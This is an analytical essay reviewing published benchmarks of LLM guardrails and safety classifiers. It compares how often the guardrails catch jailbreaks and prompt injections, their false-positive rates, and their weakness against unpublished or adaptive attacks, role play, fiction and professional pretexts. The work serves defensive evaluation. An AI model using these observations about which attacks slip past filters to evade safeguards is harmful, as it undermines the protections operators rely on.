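The study drew little public reaction. Searches turn up no reply from a cloud provider and no scholarly paper that discusses the results. Palo Alto Networks says it shared the findings with fellow members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information about attacks.

The public mentions of the study are brief. Bud Ecosystem's *A Survey on LLM Guardrails* cites one finding, the output filters' low false positive rate. Fast Feed's summary is less reliable because it describes an AI that declined to help with a weapon and then gave instructions for a bomb, but Unit 42 reports no such exchange.

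### Palo Alto Networks' interest in the result

Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, and the article advertises them near the start and at the end. One of them, Prisma AIRS, scans prompts and responses, according to LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*, which lists guardrails that work with LiteLLM's software. The cloud platforms' built-in filters do the same job, so the company gains if customers decide they are not enough.

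The study isn't obviously slanted, though. Unit 42 published enough counts for readers to find its mistakes, and it rated Platform 2 well. A company that only wanted to alarm customers could have tested looser settings, which would probably have let more jailbreaks through. And because Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, the results can't steer anyone away from a particular competitor.

The more serious problem for a buyer is that the team didn't run the same prompts through a Palo Alto product. Two of the three input filters already caught more than 90% of the jailbreaks, which left only about ten for an extra filter to catch on those platforms. The article gives no evidence that Palo Alto's products would have caught them.

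### Tests that name the products

Other researchers have named the guardrails they tested. Of these, Palit and Woods, both at the University of Edinburgh, seem to have the least stake in the outcome. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), they identified 13 tools but tested only 7, because most makers of commercial tools did not take part. They used 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks but also many attempts to override an application's instructions.

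In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrails on examples from a set of more than 100,000. They based the examples on written safety policies in eight fields, such as finance and computer code, and paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. The security company Virtue AI helped fund the work, and two of the researchers list it as an affiliation, but none of its products is among the 19.

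Two of the tests come from companies that ranked their own products. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), by Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, compared the company's guardrail with those of Amazon, Microsoft and others. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues at Beijing Caizhi Tech, tested the company's DKnownAI Guard and three competing products on 1,018 prompts from public attack datasets.

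For its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, the consultancy Wavestone tested cloud, open-source and specialist guardrails at their default settings. It first used a mix of harmless and malicious prompts, then attacked the three cloud products with an automated tool.

Amazon's and Microsoft's filters appear in most of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | Harmful content | Amazon caught | Azure caught |
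|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods | Injections and jailbreaks | Not tested | 36%, or 48% with system prompts |
| Kang and colleagues | Harmful code requests and conversations | 37% | 0.1% |
| Kuamr and colleagues | "Advanced" jailbreaks | About 99% | About 4% |
| Wavestone | Automated attacks | 95–97% | 95–97% |
| Li and colleagues | Injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests | 87% | 84% |

The third row is our conversion. Kuamr and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. If a set contains only attacks, every block is correct, and a filter that catches a share $r$ of them scores

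$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

Amazon's score of 0.994 then means about 99% caught, and Azure's 0.077 means about 4%.

Azure's results probably vary largely because the testers switched on different parts of it. Microsoft offers one detector for prompt attacks and another for harmful subjects such as violence. Palit and Woods tested the attack detector. Li and colleagues ran both and counted a block if either reacted, even at the lowest severity. The 0.1% result is probably so low because a filter for hate and violence isn't designed to stop requests for insecure code. Wavestone's setup also included a language model, so its 95–97% may include some attacks that the model refused.

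A product's name is therefore not enough to predict its performance. Even if Unit 42 had named the platforms, customers would still have needed to know the exact settings. The results also vary too much for anyone to tell which company is behind Platform 1, 2 or 3.

In Enkrypt AI's test, its own product scored slightly below Amazon's on the advanced jailbreaks, which is some reassurance that the company did not choose that set to favor its product. In the test by DKnownAI Guard's maker, DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but by small margins. It caught 822 of 852 harmful prompts, ten more than Lakera Guard, a product from a specialist security company. It allowed 150 of 166 harmless prompts, one more than Amazon's filter. The company's own researchers decided which prompts were harmless, and they don't report whether they could see the products' results at the time.

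Palit and Woods also tested LLM Guard, a free tool from Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks has since bought. It caught 60% of the malicious prompts and blocked 12% of the harmless ones. When the prompts included the application's system prompt, it caught 56% and blocked 36%. In Wavestone's test, LLM Guard let every prompt through at its default settings. Prisma AIRS is a separate product and may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that an added filter will beat a built-in one.

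### Code, role play and alarming words

The best support for Unit 42's finding about code comes from Kang and colleagues. Amazon's filter caught 31.3% of harmful single requests about insecure code and blocked 27.5% of harmless ones, so it could barely distinguish them. On conversations, it caught 71.1% of the harmful ones and blocked 60.0% of the harmless ones. The same filter blocked between 1.5% and 3.4% of harmless workplace examples based on the policies of NVIDIA, IBM and Intel, so it did not block too much in general.

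The harmless code examples in that test were harder than Unit 42's, because the researchers made them by rewriting harmful examples on the same topic. That probably explains why the error rate was so much higher than in Unit 42's test, where Platforms 1 and 2 blocked a handful of code prompts. Code caused false positives in both tests, but not necessarily for the same reason. A filter could react to the look of a long script in one test and to the subject of security in the other.

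Unit 42 could easily have missed it if a filter blocked harmless role-play requests. One of the harmless sets that Kumar and colleagues used, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, consists largely of requests for the model to act as someone, such as a travel guide or a job interviewer. Amazon's filter scored 0.112 on it, which means it allowed only about 6% of the prompts, by the same conversion applied to harmless prompts instead of attacks. The filter scored at least 0.938 on three of the other four harmless sets, so something about this set triggered the blocking.

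None of Unit 42's four harmless datasets focused on role-play. Platforms 2 and 3 missed few role-play jailbreaks, but a filter could achieve that by treating any instruction to play a character as an attack. A company that runs a language-practice or customer-training bot would want to test whether the filters block harmless role-play before choosing either platform.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Unit 42 gave no separate results for such prompts. In one configuration, Jev blocked 517 of 520 plain harmful requests at the input, but it also blocked 24 of the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest dataset. The model itself refused three more of the harmless prompts.

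Without Jev, the model answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests (67%), although none contained a jailbreak. It needed a filter much more than Unit 42's model did.

### How far the trade-off goes

Unit 42 concludes that strict filters disrupt harmless use and lenient ones let harmful content through. Wavestone tested this more directly by changing the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's guardrails. At higher settings, both blocked more malicious prompts but also more harmless ones. Even the lowest setting stopped most of the attacks, so a customer with many harmless users and little at stake might reasonably start there.

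Palit and Woods found an extreme case when they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to classify the prompts. It caught 94% of the malicious ones and blocked 44% of the harmless ones. With system prompts included, the figures rose to 99% and 86%. GPT-3.5 still had the highest overall accuracy in their tests because three quarters of the prompts were malicious, but a filter that blocks so many harmless prompts would be impractical for almost everyone.

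They also report that GPT-3.5 missed every handwritten attack once the system prompts were included, and use this result to argue for separate security tools. The result can't be right, because they report an overall catch rate of 99%. Their percentages imply that 81 of the 379 malicious prompts were handwritten, and missing all 81 would have kept the overall rate below 79%.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* presents the trade-off as close to a law: any reduction in missed harm must make a guardrail less useful, slower or more prone to false positives. This fits a single filter whose threshold moves up or down, but a customer can sometimes reduce both missed harm and false positives by choosing a better filter. In the test by Li and colleagues, Amazon's filter did better than Azure's on both harmful and harmless prompts. In Unit 42's comparison, Platform 2 matched Platform 3's detection with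 far fewer false positives.

### Public prompts and new ones

Unit 42's jailbreaks had been public for months, and a filter may do much worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 written for the study. Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the public prompts.

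The gap overstates the effect, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. By our count, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, whatever its training. The new attacks also use professional pretexts such as research or corporate work, so they may be harder to recognize.

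Still, the mixture can't explain most of the drop. The published scores imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The drop could reflect training on public prompts, harder attacks in the new set, or both, and the test can't separate the two. The drop also varied a good deal between models. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

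Palit and Woods found a similar pattern in some commercial tools. Without system prompts, Lakera Guard caught 50% of the attacks in their own set and 71% in an existing public one. They suggest that the public attacks were simpler, or that the tools had been trained on them. Azure's attack detector caught similar shares of the two sets, 36% and 39%.

The source of the attacks mattered more for Azure. With system prompts included, its filter missed 12% of the prompts from Garak, a program that tries well-known attacks, and 88% of those from another program, PromptMap. Depending on which program a tester used, the filter could have seemed excellent or nearly useless. Unit 42's high detection rates for Platforms 2 and 3 likewise come from a single list of prompts.

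Vissers writes in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* that fixed lists of test prompts, old or new, are also easier for filters to handle than an attacker who adapts, and that many filters that do well on such lists fail against adaptive attacks. Vissers cites a Palo Alto Networks product that failed in a joint study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich.

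### Classifiers for a narrow class of harm

The best evidence for classifiers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe an input and an output classifier built mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, and had language models generate training examples from it. Some imitated known jailbreak styles. The output classifier checks a response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

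The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. With the classifiers on, the rate fell to 4.4%. The refusal rate in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the 0.38-point figure comes from a different system. When Anthropic put the more practical version online as a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

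In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a new system that used one fortieth of the computing power of their baseline version and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Lightweight classifiers, some of which use the model's internal signals, screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power. The system also evaluates each response together with the preceding conversation, because the older output classifier could miss harm that was clear only in context. After 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had obtained answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

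These error rates are much lower than those of most cloud filters, but the task is different. A general filter has to cover hate speech, sexual content, crime and self-harm for customers with different rules, and the same violent scene may be acceptable to a novelist but not to a school. A classifier for chemical weapons covers one subject for one owner, who can write thousands of examples close to the line between allowed and prohibited content. Fiction also makes harmful content harder to judge in a general filter. A story about insider trading, like one that got past two of the output filters Unit 42 tested, may be harmless, whereas working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous even inside a story.

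A narrow subject also makes a low refusal rate easier to achieve, since few ordinary users ask about anything close to it. The rate may be much higher than average among chemists and biologists. A classifier trained only on weapons would have let most of Unit 42's jailbreaks through, because they were outside the subject it was designed to block.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent commercial filters. It tests AI agents on suspicious office tasks and on harmless versions of the same tasks. The AI vendors' own safety filters, some of them aimed at cyberattacks, ended 10 of 13,500 runs. All ten were on suspicious tasks, and eight were on the same task. The filters left the models to handle almost all of the suspicious tasks on their own, perhaps because many fell outside the subjects the filters were meant to cover.
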